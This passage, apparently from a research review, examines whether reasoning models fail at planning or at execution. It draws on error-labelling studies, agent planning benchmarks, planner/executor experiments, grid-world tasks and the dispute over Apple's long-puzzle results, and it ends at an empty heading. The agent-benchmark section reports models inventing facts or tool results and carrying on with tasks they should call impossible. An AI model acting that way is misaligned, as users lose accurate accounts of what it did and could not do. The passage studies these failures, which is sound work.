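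The 900 failures come from at most 60 different problems, because the two years of the AIME contain only 60 and the model attempted each one five times per language. They show in some detail how one model fails on a few dozen questions.

Conceptual errors can come from missing knowledge or from failure to use stored knowledge, and the Telugu results separate these two causes. Conceptual errors made up 14 per cent of failures when the model reasoned in English about questions written in Telugu, and 28 per cent when it reasoned in Telugu. The model had the same parameters, and so the same stored knowledge, in both cases. Unless Gemini judges Telugu traces differently, the increase must come largely from facts that the model failed to recall or apply while writing Telugu.

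### Unsystematic search

Some problems require a solver to work through many possibilities without skipping any. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) tested whether reasoning models do this. They describe a problem as a set of states, rules for moving between them, a starting state and one or more goals. They call a search systematic if it obeys the rules, reaches a goal and has no wasted steps.

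The study used eight tasks that have standard algorithms. They include listing every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items, counting islands on a grid, and the 24 game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The models had to write their steps in a fixed format so a program could compare each trace with a correct search. The six models ranged from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

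Lu and colleagues found eight types of failure. In five, the search broke the problem's rules (for example, by using a number twice in the 24 game), skipped regions it needed to cover, backtracked to the wrong point, revisited earlier states, or got stuck. One trace alternated between two candidate solutions for the 24 game about 90 times, until the model ran out of tokens. The other three were using out-of-date information, making a miscalculation or wrong lookup in an otherwise sound search, and giving a final answer that did not match the working.

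Lu and colleagues suggest, as a potential cause, that models skip regions because they lack clear rules for backtracking or a global plan. Skipping regions would then be a planning failure, and a common one, since every model found a smaller share of the orderings on the ordering task as the number of orderings grew, and the smaller models declined sooner. But an execution error could produce the same list of orderings. A model might have a good scheme, such as fixing the first item and then ordering the rest, and lose its place halfway. The paper gives no percentages for the eight types, so we can't compare its planning share with the 6.5 per cent in ATAR.

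Benchmarks of short problems may miss this weakness altogether. Lu and colleagues consider a search through a tree with two branches at each decision, *d* levels deep, in which *m* of the endpoints are solutions. If the model keeps both branches open at each decision with probability *q*, its chance of finding a solution is

success = 1 − (1 − *q*^(*d*−1))^*m*

With *q* = 0.9 and ten solutions, the chance of finding at least one is 99 per cent for a tree of 10 levels and 38 per cent for one of 30. The formula treats the solutions as independent, which is not quite true when they share branches, but the pattern is plausible. A model that skips a tenth of its branches will still solve almost all short problems with many acceptable answers, so traces from such problems contain few failures of this type to label.

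The largest collection of labelled traces labels behaviour rather than the causes of errors. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) analysed 192,000 traces from 18 models and 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. The researchers marked where each trace showed any of 28 elements of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a step, working backwards from the goal or judging what one knows. Older accounts give smaller numbers because the first version had 171,485 traces from 17 models and 54 from people, according to The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think*.

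Models used nearly all of these elements but differed from people in when they used them. Most often, a model began to build a solution before it had worked out what the problem consisted of, whereas successful traces from both models and people first identified the relevant features and constraints. This is the strongest large-scale sign of a planning weakness, but it is a correlation. Easier problems may make it more likely both that a trace starts this way and that its answer is right.

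Li and colleagues then instructed models to reason in the order found in successful traces. For a moral dilemma, this meant isolating the competing positions, listing possible resolutions and then tracing the consequences of each. The strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems, which have no single clear method or answer, and 18.8 points on dilemmas. Weaker models lost accuracy. The Decoder reported that in the first version of the study, two models, with 8 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, lost up to 70 per cent of their accuracy on some well-structured tasks. Advice about how to approach a problem thus seems to help most when the problem is vague and the model is capable enough to follow the advice.

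### One wrong answer, several labels

Zhang and colleagues reproduce a trace that shows how much an error's label depends on the labelling scheme. The trace comes from a method that explores several lines of reasoning. In the problem, Mark buys 12 cars at $20,000 each, pays 10 per cent tax and pays $1,000 to register each car, for a total of $276,000. The model correctly planned to find the cost of all 12 cars, take 10 per cent of that as tax, find the total registration cost and add the three amounts. It then calculated the tax on only one car, adding $2,000 instead of $24,000, and arrived at $254,000.

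Because the plan is written out, this is clearly an execution error. If the model had made the same calculation without writing a plan, the reader would see the tax on one car and no step that multiplies it by 12. Wang, Xu and colleagues would class that as a missing step, the kind of error that explicit planning was meant to prevent. It would also be a missing step in *Masked Thought*, and a minor one. In the scheme of Barua and colleagues, it could be a reasoning error, or a misread problem if the labeller thinks the model mistook what the tax applied to. It couldn't be a miscalculation, since 10 per cent of $20,000 is $2,000.

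The example also suggests one reason why the share of planning failures in ATAR was so low. ATAR's plans are visible, so a reader can see when a model departs from a good plan. When a model writes no plan, the reader has to guess it from the steps, and an omitted step looks like a flaw in the plan.

The table below shows how much the share of errors attributed to planning in each study depends on which categories are counted. The narrow count includes only categories for bad plans or missing steps. The broad count adds misunderstood problems and faulty reasoning, since either could involve a wrong choice of subgoals. The broad figures are upper limits because those added categories also contain ordinary logical slips.

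| Study | Model and task | Labeller | Planning, narrow | Planning, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | GPT-3, GSM8K | The researchers | 26% | 85% |
| Wang, Caccia and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | GPT-4, checked by hand | 0% | 32% |
| Wang, Caccia and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, MATH | GPT-4, checked by hand | 0% | 44% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models tested with ATAR, six benchmarks | The researchers | 6.5% | 78.5% |
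| Barua and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-70B reasoning in English, AIME | Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly checked | 0% | 48 to 78% |

In most rows, the gap between the two readings is larger than the differences between studies in either column. The zeros mean only that the researchers had no category for planning. The survey by Song and colleagues has no such category either. It sorts reasoning by whether it involves the physical world and by whether it is intuitive or formal. The percentage of failures caused by planning is therefore hard to interpret without the definition of planning used.

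### Agents that have tools

Records of failures by agents, which are models that call tools and read the results, show which errors persist when tools are available and which ones the tools introduce. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 4,209 test cases in 22 fields for *Agent Planning Benchmark* and gave them to 12 models. In one setting, a model had to write a complete plan, with every tool call, before seeing any result. In another, it saw a partly finished run, including the tool results, and chose the next one to three actions. A language model judged the answers against reference solutions and could mark several errors in one case.

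The table gives the error rates for GPT-5, which wrote the most correct complete plans, and for Qwen3-VL-30B, a weaker open model.

| Error, as a percentage of cases | GPT-5, whole plan | GPT-5, next actions | Qwen3-VL-30B, whole plan | Qwen3-VL-30B, next actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the goal | 0.3 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 8.0 |
| Stopped early or left out subtasks | 2.9 | 0.8 | 26.3 | 3.2 |
| Broke an instruction or constraint | 16.4 | 5.9 | 50.0 | 9.9 |
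| Wrong order, missing prerequisite or other faulty logic | 6.3 | 16.3 | 38.1 | 38.4 |
| Misused a tool | 2.3 | 8.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 |
| Invented facts or results | 3.8 | 0.0 | 32.8 | 1.3 |

The weaker model made almost no inventions or omissions when it could see what the tools had returned. But it put steps in the wrong order or missed prerequisites in 38 per cent of cases in both settings, and GPT-5 made these errors more often when choosing the next action than when writing a full plan. The comparison is imperfect because the two settings use different cases and choosing a few actions is a shorter task. Still, it suggests that seeing tool results helps models correct a plan's false assumptions more than its logic.

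Like a model that writes its whole plan first, a text-only pipeline has to invent a value or stop when a later step needs one that only a tool could return. Models often carry on when they should stop. Sun and colleagues removed a necessary tool from some cases, so that the right response was to say that the task was impossible. GPT-5 did so in 75 per cent of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16 per cent and Qwen3-VL-30B in 2 per cent. When the request lacked necessary information, the figures were 40, 19 and 10 per cent. When a model carries on without a necessary tool, the failure looks like bad planning in the trace, because the plan relies on something that isn't there. Giving the model the tool would fix the failure, and so would a plan that recognised the gap.

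With tools, a model can also choose the wrong one, an error that a text-only pipeline cannot make. When Sun and colleagues added irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones, the share of complete plans that were correct fell from 77 to 55 per cent for GPT-5 and from 79 to 67 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The drop was at most 6.7 points when models chose only the next actions. Adding a large set of tools to supply missing facts may therefore make planning worse.

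This benchmark does not measure what share of agents' failures comes from planning. It examines only plans, so it counts every failure as a planning failure, including invented facts and misused tools. To check that plans affect outcomes, Sun and colleagues tested revised plans on 400 tasks from two other benchmarks, in which the tools actually ran, and results improved for all three models they tried. The 12 models in the main benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, and the gap between GPT-5 and the weaker models suggests that current models would make fewer errors of most types.

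### How reliable the labels are

For the long logs of agents, human annotators agreed only moderately on what went wrong, and GPT-5 often disagreed with them. The counts from text-only traces were checked less thoroughly. Barua and colleagues report high agreement between Gemini and native speakers, who reviewed 20 of its labels in each of four languages. A sample of 20 would expose a very bad labeller, but even if a reviewer agreed with all 20, Gemini could still be wrong about one time in seven. Gemini also had to choose a single most critical mistake for each answer, even when a long chain of thought contained several attempts.

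Labelling mistakes distort the shares of small categories most. Suppose a study has four categories, and the labeller is right nine times out of ten and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three. A category that caused no failures would still receive 3.3 per cent of the labels. A reported share of 6.5 per cent would correspond to a true share of about 3.7 per cent, while a reported 42 per cent would correspond to about 45. Sampling adds further uncertainty, so with 300 failures, a measured 6.5 per cent could reflect a share anywhere from about 4 to 9 per cent. Real labellers do not spread their mistakes evenly, though. One who cannot see the model's plan, or who tends to blame the first odd sentence, may greatly overstate or understate the planning share.

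Model traces may also be harder to diagnose than human ones. Li and colleagues found that when people get a problem wrong, their thinking aloud becomes incoherent and includes more remarks about what they do and don't know. Model traces remain highly coherent even when the answer is wrong. A reader looking for the point where the reasoning becomes incoherent will often not find one in a model's trace, and may instead pick whichever step seems weakest.

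Lu and colleagues avoided the problem by using a program to find the errors. The program applies the same rules to every trace, so repeated runs always mark the same places where a search left the permitted states. This works only for tasks whose correct procedure is known in advance, and only if the model writes in the required format, which may change how it reasons. Open questions about history or law have no such procedure, so their labels still depend on a reader's judgement.

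## Experiments that separate planning from execution

In some experiments, researchers split a task into planning and execution and change only one of them. On school word problems and logic puzzles, models are usually weaker at execution. When the answer is a list of actions, they look weaker at planning, although the scoring exaggerates the difference.

### Three ways to solve a plan

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied why a chain of thought helps on some tasks and not on others in *To CoT or Not to CoT*. They collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers, in which chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics, 6.9 in logic and less than one point elsewhere. In their own tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, 94 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's gain from chain of thought came from the 11 per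 cent of questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the response.

This pattern suggests that a chain of thought mostly helps models to calculate. To test that, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. By planning they meant turning a question into a formal specification of its variables and the relations between them. For mathematics the plan was a Python program, and for logic it was a set of statements in first-order logic. They compared five settings:

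- The model answers immediately.
- The model writes a chain of thought, then answers.
- The model writes a formal plan, then answers immediately.
- The model writes a formal plan, works through it step by step, then answers.
- The model writes a formal plan, and a Python interpreter or a logic solver called Z3 computes the answer.

The experiments used five datasets: GSM8K; GSM8K-Hard, which has the same problems with larger numbers; two sets of logic puzzles from ContextHub; and FOLIO, which asks whether a conclusion follows from statements in English. When the software could not run a plan, the researchers counted a mathematics answer as wrong and guessed at random on a logic question. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B in per cent.

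| Setting | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub, deductive | ContextHub, abductive | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 39.1 | 12.8 | 50.0 | 58.9 | 69.5 |
| Chain of thought | 96.1 | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 | 72.4 |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 42.2 | 15.8 | 53.5 | 63.1 | 72.9 |
| Plan, then chain of thought | 94.7 | 49.7 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 73.9 |
| Plan, then external solver | 94.4 | 68.0 | 91.7 | 73.9 | 70.0 |

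Writing a plan before an immediate answer added only three or four points on each dataset, while a chain of thought added 57 on GSM8K. Plans helped smaller models more in a few cases. For example, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.0 to 55.8 per cent on the deductive puzzles. But this comparison reveals little about the quality of the plans, because a model that has to answer immediately has no room to carry out even a perfect plan.

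The external solver is more informative. It executes exactly, so any remaining error must come from the plan, its notation or the answer key. Across four models and five datasets, the solver scored highest in 12 of the 20 combinations. It did so for every model on GSM8K-Hard and the deductive puzzles, but for only one model on GSM8K and none on FOLIO.

The share of failures that exact execution removed also varied. For Llama 3.1 70B, using the solver instead of working through a plan in text cut failures on the deductive puzzles by about three quarters, from 34.5 to 8.3 per cent. It removed just over a third of failures on GSM8K-Hard and none on GSM8K. These are net changes, and the plans were not identical because the solver's prompts differed from those in the other settings with a plan.

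With the interpreter doing the arithmetic, Llama 3.1 70B scored 94.4 per cent on the original GSM8K problems and 68.0 per cent on GSM8K-Hard, which uses larger numbers. Python multiplies large numbers as accurately as small ones, so miscalculation cannot explain the drop. Larger numbers may make some of the stories absurd, which could mislead the model or make some answers in the key wrong. The model may also have seen the original problems in training.

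On FOLIO, the solver did worse mainly because it could not run some of the models' plans. It failed to run 17 per cent of the plans from Llama 3.1 70B and 47 per cent of those from the smaller Mistral 7B. If guesses replaced the failed plans and were right a third of the time, as FOLIO has three answer choices, Llama's plans gave the right answer in about 77 per cent of the cases where they ran. The questions in those cases may have been easier, but a model reading its own plan can ignore a notation error that would stop a solver.

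Sprague and colleagues call a chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a symbolic solver. That description fits the deductive puzzles and large-number arithmetic better than GSM8K, where three of the four models did better with an ordinary chain of thought than with a solver.

These results are dated, since the models are from 2024 or earlier and none was a reasoning model. Newer models probably gain less from a solver on short problems. In this experiment, the solver's lead over a chain of thought on GSM8K-Hard was 24 points for Mistral 7B but 18 for GPT-4o mini. The benefit of code has lasted longer on hard problems, as Lin and Xu found when they tested Qwen3-8B, a 2025 reasoning model, on competition problems.

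Plans can also help when no software runs them. In *Unlocking Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models by Scaling Code-Form Planning*, Wen, Guan and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to write a short pseudocode plan before each response. Across 13 benchmarks, these models scored on average 25.1 per cent higher, in relative terms, than models trained on the same data without plans. The advantage was larger on more complex problems. Unlike the models that answered immediately after planning, these could write out their working, so they had room to use the plan. Planning was therefore a weakness in small models of that period, though some of the gain may come from the extra text.

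### Supplying solved steps

*STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) measures how many solved steps a model needs before it can solve a problem it first failed. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, breaks each problem into subtasks, solves them and writes several new versions of the problem. Version *j* includes the first *j* subtasks with their answers. If the model under test fails the original problem, it tries these versions, and An and colleagues record the smallest *j* that lets it succeed. They tested six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, difficult competition problems from MATH, and questions about dates and times from the Test of Time benchmark.

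In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. An and colleagues describe a model that gets this wrong even when told that Janet uses seven eggs, but gets it right when also told that nine are left, so *j* is 2 for this problem.

This result doesn't show whether the model lacked a plan or made an execution error. "Nine eggs are left" gives the result of a subtraction, which is part of execution. It also indicates that the model needs the number of eggs left, which is a subgoal and so part of the plan. And it shortens the problem, which leaves fewer chances for errors. A model that subtracts badly, one that doesn't plan the subtraction and one that loses track in long solutions could all have *j* = 2.

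A control by An and colleagues partly separates these explanations. For each of three models, they took 515 to 616 time problems that the model had failed alone but solved with revealed steps, so accuracy with the steps was 100 per cent by construction. They then kept the wording but replaced each revealed answer with a placeholder such as "[VALUE]". Accuracy fell to 7.6 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B, 14.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and 13.3 for Granite 3.3 8B.

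Naming the early subgoals without their values rarely led these models to correct answers, which suggests that their errors came from execution. But the placeholders may have caused errors by making the problem appear to lack data, and the revealed steps never included the whole plan. A cleaner control would list every subtask in order and leave all the calculation to the model.

Some failures had little to do with planning. In one group of 61 time problems, the last subtask was to write the answer in JSON, a standard data format. Llama 3.2 3B failed 59 per cent of these problems even when the prompt contained the answers to all the other subtasks. It may have used the wrong format, or ignored the supplied answers and redone the work. Qwen2.5 7B solved 67 per cent of the same problems without help and the rest with some help.

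On the competition problems, the most common obstacle looks more like planning. Depending on the model, 41 to 63 problems became solvable once the prompt included the step that translates the problem into algebra, compared with 17 to 29 for multi-step arithmetic. Sprague and colleagues would count that translation as planning. However, the method always reveals early steps first, which favours translation because it usually comes at the start. The sample is also easier than the benchmark because An and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-OSS-120B solved in every version, which removed about 40 per cent of the competition problems.

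### Swapping the planner or the executor

Another approach is to give planning and execution to different models. In *Planner and Executor*, Berrayana, Heakl and colleagues (2025) had LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, write a short list of hints. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model then answered with almost no further reasoning. For each failure, they tried replacing the planner with the Llama model and, separately, the executor with LLaDA. They counted a planning failure if the new planner fixed the answer and an execution failure if the new executor fixed it.

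| Benchmark | Failures fixed by a new planner (%) | Failures fixed by a new executor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy science questions | 66.7 | 28.6 |
| ARC, harder science questions | 56.5 | 54.6 |
| MMLU | 31.5 | 19.2 |
| DART, level 1 mathematics | 41.5 | 43.6 |
| DART, level 2 | 21.4 | 24.1 |
| DART, level 3 | 13.6 | 16.9 |
| DART, level 4 | 11.1 | 15.8 |
| DART, level 5 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

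Berrayana and colleagues conclude that most errors come from the planner. Their table only weakly supports this, since the new planner fixed more failures than the other change on only five of the nine benchmarks. The two columns also don't divide up the failures, because one failure can count in both, if each change fixes it on its own, or in neither. On the hardest DART problems, at least 84 per cent of failures remained whichever change was made, and on AIME at least 96 per cent did.

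The percentages depend on how good the replacement is, as well as on what the original got wrong. The 3-billion-parameter Llama solved only 3.5 per cent of the AIME problems alone, so its plans were unlikely to fix many failed attempts. This caution also applies to any pipeline in which the planner and the model that searches for information differ in size. Some samples of failures are also small. The pipeline got about 90 per cent of the easy science questions right, which leaves about 20 failures if the sample had 200 questions.

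In a second version, the planner did not write text but passed its internal numerical representations to the executor through a small network trained on 35,000 examples. The new executor then fixed more failures than the new planner on seven of the nine benchmarks. This pipeline is no longer text-only, but the result suggests that some of the planner's errors came from putting its plan into words.

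### When the plan is the answer

In some tasks, the model's answer is itself a plan, and a program carries it out. *LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) is such a test, set in a grid world with rooms, doors, keys and other objects. The prompt gives the position of every object and the effect of each of the six actions, so the model has all the facts it needs. The current version covers seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, though Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones.

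Malek and colleagues test three abilities. In the first task, the model gets a list of actions and predicts where the agent ends up. In the second, it writes a list of actions to reach an object. In the third, it gets a longer mission and writes the subgoals, such as opening a door or picking up a key, and a program carries them out without being given the mission. Malek and colleagues score these subgoals twice, first as written and then with the program adding any steps needed to reach them. The table shows the percentage of the longest problems solved in a single attempt.

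| Model | Predicts the result of 26 or more actions | Writes a route that needs over 30 actions | Writes 10 or more subgoals, unaided | Same missions, program fills gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 93 | 36 | 0 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77 | 22 | 0 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 13 | 0 | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 6 | 0 | 56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18 | 2 | 0 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 14 | 0 | 0 | 53 |
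| Llama 4 Scout | 5 | 0 | 0 | 58 |

Kimi K2.5 and the two Claude models could usually follow a long plan but could rarely write one. The prediction and route tasks use different maps, so the columns are not exactly comparable, but the gaps are large. The prediction scores suggest that the best models can now execute plans reliably in text, at least when each step is simple.

No model wrote a complete list of subgoals for any of the 19 missions that needed ten or more, even with three attempts. Yet the program could finish more than half of the missions from each model's subgoals. The models' subgoals reflected the goal but left out steps on the way to it. In one mission, GPT-5.4 included the red door named in the instructions but not the other doors along the route.

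The zeros overstate the models' weakness somewhat. To succeed unaided, a model had to follow the program's conventions, such as dropping an object at the end of some missions, so a sensible plan could fail for a minor omission. The sample was also small. With only 19 missions, a model that solved 15 per cent of such missions within three attempts would still score zero about one time in twenty. Malek and colleagues left each model's reasoning controls at the default setting, so longer reasoning might have helped.

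In their responses, the Claude models planned a route by working out the distance to the target, proposing a path with a single turn and checking the object list for obstacles. If they found one, they moved the path by a row or column and checked again. This often works on short routes, but some maps have no clear path of this shape. Successful routes were close to the shortest possible, but the success rate fell sharply with distance. The models' weakness is therefore more in searching for a route than in carrying out each step.

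Plans can also fail by breaking the rules. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) separated plans that contain an illegal move, such as walking through a wall, from legal plans that miss the goal. Their tasks included Sokoban, which involves pushing boxes around a map, and Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks with a robot. They asked DeepSeek V3 to write out the result of each small step, such as listing the moves available from a square. A simulator then found the first illegal move, and they added the correct result for that step to the prompt as an example. They repeated this for 60 training problems. On each task's 100 test problems, the model worked alone in a single call.

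| Task | Legal plans before corrections (%) | Plans that reach the goal before (%) | Legal plans after (%) | Plans that reach the goal after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with two rooms | 40 | 33 | 89 | 89 |
| Maze | 20 | 16 | 40 | 21 |
| Sokoban map without boxes | 21 | 17 | 63 | 49 |
| Sokoban with one box | 19 | 13 | 46 | 20 |
| Blocksworld | 50 | 48 | 68 | 66 |

The result is clearest in Blocksworld, because the corrections there dealt only with illegal moves. The number of legal plans and the number of plans that reached the goal both rose by 18. DeepSeek V3 could often find a good order for moving the blocks but failed because it made an illegal move. The prompt contained all the rules, so the model was failing to apply information it already had.

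In Sokoban with one box, by contrast, the corrections produced 27 more legal plans but only seven more solutions, and the number of legal plans that missed the goal rose from 6 to 26. Fixing the illegal moves exposed planning failures. For example, pushing a box into a corner is legal but leaves it stuck, and the model has to look several moves ahead to avoid this. Kumar and Cohen suggest that corrections to single steps cannot fully teach this skill.

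In the four grid tasks, the corrections could also flag a legal but wasteful move, so they may have taught some planning. They also restated facts about the map, such as which moves are open from a given square. When Kumar and Cohen replaced half of the corrections with random results, the share of Claude Haiku 4.5's maze plans that were legal fell from 57 to 36 per cent, so the content of the corrections mattered. With accurate corrections, 55 per cent of that model's maze plans reached the goal, so almost all its legal plans succeeded. The wide gap in the table between legal and successful maze plans is therefore due more to DeepSeek V3 than to the maze.

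### Why the two kinds of task disagree

The wording of a school word problem usually suggests most of the steps needed to solve it. For example, the GSM8K problem about Janet's eggs gives the quantities in roughly the order a solver needs them. GPT-OSS-120B divided the average GSM8K problem into only about four subtasks. The remaining work is mostly calculation, where a text-only model can make errors that an interpreter would avoid. Competition problems give fewer clues to the method, so they depend more on planning.

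In a grid world, each step is trivial, but the prompt doesn't suggest an order. With six possible actions at each step, there are about 2 × 10²³ sequences of 30 actions. Checking one takes only 30 steps, but finding one that works requires some method of search. If researchers supply the method, as some have done by giving models the algorithm for a long puzzle, the task becomes a test of execution again.

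Differences in scoring add to the contrast. Sprague and colleagues could see a plan and its execution separately, so a wrong multiplication counted against execution. In the grid world, the model outputs only a list of actions, which a program carries out perfectly. Every failure therefore looks like a planning failure, even if the model chose a good route but miscounted the squares. In the prediction task, the best models seldom miscount when they only have to follow a route, but the task doesn't measure how often they miscount while also choosing the route and checking it against a list of up to 180 objects.

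A tool could still help when a model fails at planning in these tasks. Breadth-first search, a standard method that explores all positions one move away, then two moves away and so on, solves every route problem in LLM-BabyBench. A model with a code interpreter could write that program in a few lines, provided it recognised the problem and copied the map correctly. The code could then find the plan itself, whereas in word problems it carries out a plan that the model has already made.

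## The dispute over long puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models could solve small versions of four puzzles but failed almost completely on larger ones, even when the prompt included a solving method. Critics blamed the test, arguing that some answers were too long to write, some of the puzzles had no solution, and the models should have had tools. In later experiments, models without tools got much further by making a single move per call.

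### Where accuracy collapsed

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems that they could make harder without changing the rules, and that models were less likely to have seen in training than published competition problems. They used the Tower of Hanoi and three others:

- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers stand in a row on either side of an empty cell and have to swap sides. A checker moves only forwards, by sliding into the empty cell or by jumping into it over one checker of the other colour.
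- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the model has to combine two stacks of blocks into one that alternates between them, moving only the top block of a stack each time.

The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now several generations old. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move made a solution a failure, though a solution could be longer than necessary.

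| Puzzle | Moves needed | Size at which most models fell to about zero | Moves at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 or 9 disks | 255 or 511 |
| Checker Jumping | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | Roughly proportional to *n* | 3 pairs | 11 |
| Blocks World | Roughly proportional to *n* | 30 blocks | At least 30 |

The number of moves does not explain these differences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but often broke the rules by the fourth move of River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing problems are rare in training data. They doubt that search explains the gap, because there are far fewer ways to make 11 crossings than 255 disk moves. But a model that knows the standard Tower of Hanoi method doesn't have to search, while River Crossing has no equally familiar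 method, so the shorter puzzle may require more planning.

To separate planning from execution, Shojaee and colleagues also put a solving method in the prompt for two of the puzzles. Accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as without the method. They conclude that the models have trouble executing steps as well as finding a strategy.

This is convincing for the Tower of Hanoi. The prompt contained the standard recursive method, which determines every move. The method is to shift all the disks but the largest out of the way, move the largest, then put the others back on top of it. The prompt said only that the model *could* use the method, so some attempts may have ignored it. But the models very probably knew this textbook method already, which would also explain why supplying it changed so little.

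The Checker Jumping result is much weaker evidence about execution. The supplied method is to try each possible move in turn and back up at a dead end. It doesn't specify the correct moves in advance, so the model still has to work through the dead ends in text. Failure on this puzzle could therefore be a failure of search.

### Output limits and unsolvable problems

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), lists Anthropic's model Claude Opus as first author and Alex Lawsen as second. It argues that models fail at the Tower of Hanoi because the answer is so long. The number of moves roughly doubles with each disk, so a model may stop early because the full list won't fit within its output limit.

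Output length can explain failures only from about 12 disks upwards. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, the full list takes about 2,600 tokens for eight disks, 41,000 for 12 and 82,000 for 13. The prompt also asked for a complete list whenever the model explored a solution, so writing a 12-disk list twice would exceed the limit of 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues removed sizes above 12 from a revised version of their paper. Length can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the first wrong move typically came at around move 40.

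Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling caused the collapse by making DeepSeek-R1 always write its most likely next token. The model then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out randomness as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out the build-up of errors over many steps, because the most likely token can still be wrong at any of the 255 moves that eight disks require.

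A constant error rate doesn't fit the results either. If the first mistake comes at around move 40, the error rate is roughly 2 per cent per move, and at that rate a model would complete the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle only about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time, so its error rate must have been higher on the larger puzzles, because of either the extra disks or the longer answer.

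Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asked for only the next few moves, then started a new prompt from the resulting position. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. No reply had to be long, but the model began to fail at around eight disks.

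Output length is therefore not the whole cause, but the experiment doesn't show that execution errors explain the rest. The prompts were close to Apple's standard ones and apparently contained no strategy. The model had to work out how to continue from a half-finished position, which requires some planning. In a second version, two copies of the model took turns, and performance was worse, with trouble starting at four disks. In most trials the two copies made no illegal moves but shuffled disks back and forth without finishing, which looks like a planning failure.

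The complaint that some problems were unsolvable is correct. A River Crossing puzzle has a solution only if the boat holds at least four people, or if the number of pairs is at most 2*k* − 1, where *k* is the number of people the boat holds. Apple's boat held three people for puzzles with more than three pairs, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible. Shojaee and colleagues also removed those sizes, and replied that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, a solvable size.

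That reply holds for the models they tested. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat. It also solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which took up to 200 moves. That puzzle is long but simple, because one pair can ferry the other 99 across one at a time, in 99 crossings and 98 returns. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where this method fails because the boat can't hold two full pairs. Those puzzles are much shorter but have few solutions, so difficulty in River Crossing seems to depend much more on how hard it is to find a plan than on the number of moves.

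### Does writing a program count as planning?

The critics' most interesting evidence is that the same models can write a short program that prints the whole Tower of Hanoi solution. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) take this as a sign that the models can still plan at a high level but fail in execution.

Other critics tested models with tools. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan of Pfizer blame the text-only setting in their 2025 comment on the Apple paper. They report that one model called a puzzle impossible when limited to text, but solved it and harder versions once it had tools. In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Zhao Song, Song Yue and Jiahao Zhang (2025) gave models a Python interpreter and a scratchpad for storing intermediate work. With these tools, reasoning models beat their non-reasoning counterparts at every level of difficulty. Unlike the interpreter, the scratchpad returns only what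 the model itself wrote, so a text-only pipeline could do much the same by passing notes between calls.

Shojaee and colleagues object that solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data as standard code, so running that code reveals nothing about reasoning. They compare their test to a mathematics exam where students must integrate by hand, because the teacher could get the answer from software but wants to know whether the students understand the method.

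That is a reasonable way to design an exam, but the purpose here is to find out which part of the work failed. If planning means choosing the subgoals and their order, a correct Tower of Hanoi program is a complete plan, whether the model worked it out or remembered it. The model had the plan but could not carry it out in text, so its failure was in execution. The result leaves open whether the model could plan for a puzzle it had never seen.

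In River Crossing, by contrast, a model could succeed with a program even if it could not find the order of the crossings itself. With five pairs, there are at most 2,048 ways to place the ten people and the boat on the two banks, so a short program can search them all and find the order, as code does for routes in the grid world.

### One move per call

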